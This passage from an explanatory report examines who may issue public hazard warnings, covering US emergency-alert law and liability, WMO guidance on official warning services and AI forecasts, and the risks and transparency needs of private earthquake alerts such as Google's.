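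The Commission can add a use to the list if it belongs to one of the eight areas the Act covers and is at least as dangerous as those already listed. In the first annual review, many member states saw no need for changes, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). They thought it was too early to judge rules that had not yet taken effect.

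### Who may send alerts in the United States

In the United States, federal, state, local and tribal agencies authorised by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) send wireless emergency alerts through a system that FEMA runs. Phone companies only deliver the messages, and a technology company cannot issue one on its own authority.

In 2006, Congress passed the main law on delivering emergency alerts to phones. The U.S. Code's *Federal Communications Commission duties* lets phone companies choose whether to carry the alerts, but those that decline must tell their customers. A company that carries the alerts and follows the rules is not liable to its customers for harm caused by sending an alert or failing to send one. Customers may turn off most kinds of alert, but not those from the president or the head of FEMA.

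The protection covers both kinds of error, so a phone company has no legal reason to hold back an alert that might be false. It also has less reason to fix a network that delivers alerts late, though the Federal Communications Commission can enforce its technical standards.

The false alert of December 2025 reached people through FEMA's system, the MyShake app and phone operating systems. If someone had been hurt while rushing for cover, the law would have protected a phone company that delivered the alert through FEMA's system. The law does not mention apps or operating systems that send alerts by their own routes, so their developers would probably have needed another defence. Whether the issuing agency is liable depends on other federal and state laws.

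### Private alerts and the single official voice

International guidance favours official control of warnings. In October 2025, the member countries of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) approved technical regulations meant to establish national weather services in national law as the authoritative source of warnings (WMO, *World Meteorological Congress endorses actions to promote AI for forecasts and warnings*, 2025). The following month, a WMO (2025) call to governments, companies and researchers stressed the importance of these services' "single official and authoritative voice".

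WMO's policy overview, *Artificial intelligence*, makes human experts responsible for evaluating AI forecasts and interpreting their uncertainty. It warns that the models may do worse in rare events and in places with few observations. Countries with few weather stations also tend to have the weakest forecasting services, so the countries that could benefit most from AI forecasts may get the least reliable ones.

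WMO has a stake in the matter because its members run the services whose role it defends. Its guidance also covers only weather, climate and water, not earthquakes, for which many countries have Google's alerts but no public warning network.

Where no public network exists, people who don't get a private alert usually get none. Because taking cover takes so little effort, people benefit even from a system that is often wrong or misses half of all damaging earthquakes. Tobin told National Geographic that phones could be a useful and important way to detect earthquakes, but also expressed concerns.

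One concern is that governments will decide they need not build an earthquake warning system because Google already has one. Suppose Google's alerts catch 50 of every 100 damaging earthquakes in a country, and a public network would catch 80. If the government cancels the network, people will get no warning of 30 earthquakes that it would have caught. Google says its alerts are only supplementary, but that does not prevent the cancellation, because the decision is the government's.

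The case for official control is stronger when the advice is to evacuate, because officials know which roads are open and where the shelters are. A private evacuation alert that contradicted official advice could send people into traffic or towards the hazard.

Countries with weak weather services can get better forecasts without a second organization issuing public warnings. In a pilot project in Malawi, national forecasters run a Norwegian AI model themselves, compare it with their existing forecasts and judge whether it is good enough to use in warnings. WMO and Google have tested AI flood forecasting with the national services of the Czech Republic, Nigeria, Uruguay and Viet Nam. This approach keeps one public body responsible for the warning, but it takes staff and money that some services lack.

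A government with no earthquake network of its own could accept a private company's alerts on condition that the company publishes its results soon after every damaging earthquake, including how many people should have received an alert but did not. *From speed to trust* (Wang and Qin, 2026) proposes similar openness for AI weather forecasts, with standard labels on the forecasts and *model cards*, short documents that describe a model and its limits. Residents would still need a record of past misses to judge how much to rely on a forecast, since a label saying that it came from AI would not show them that.
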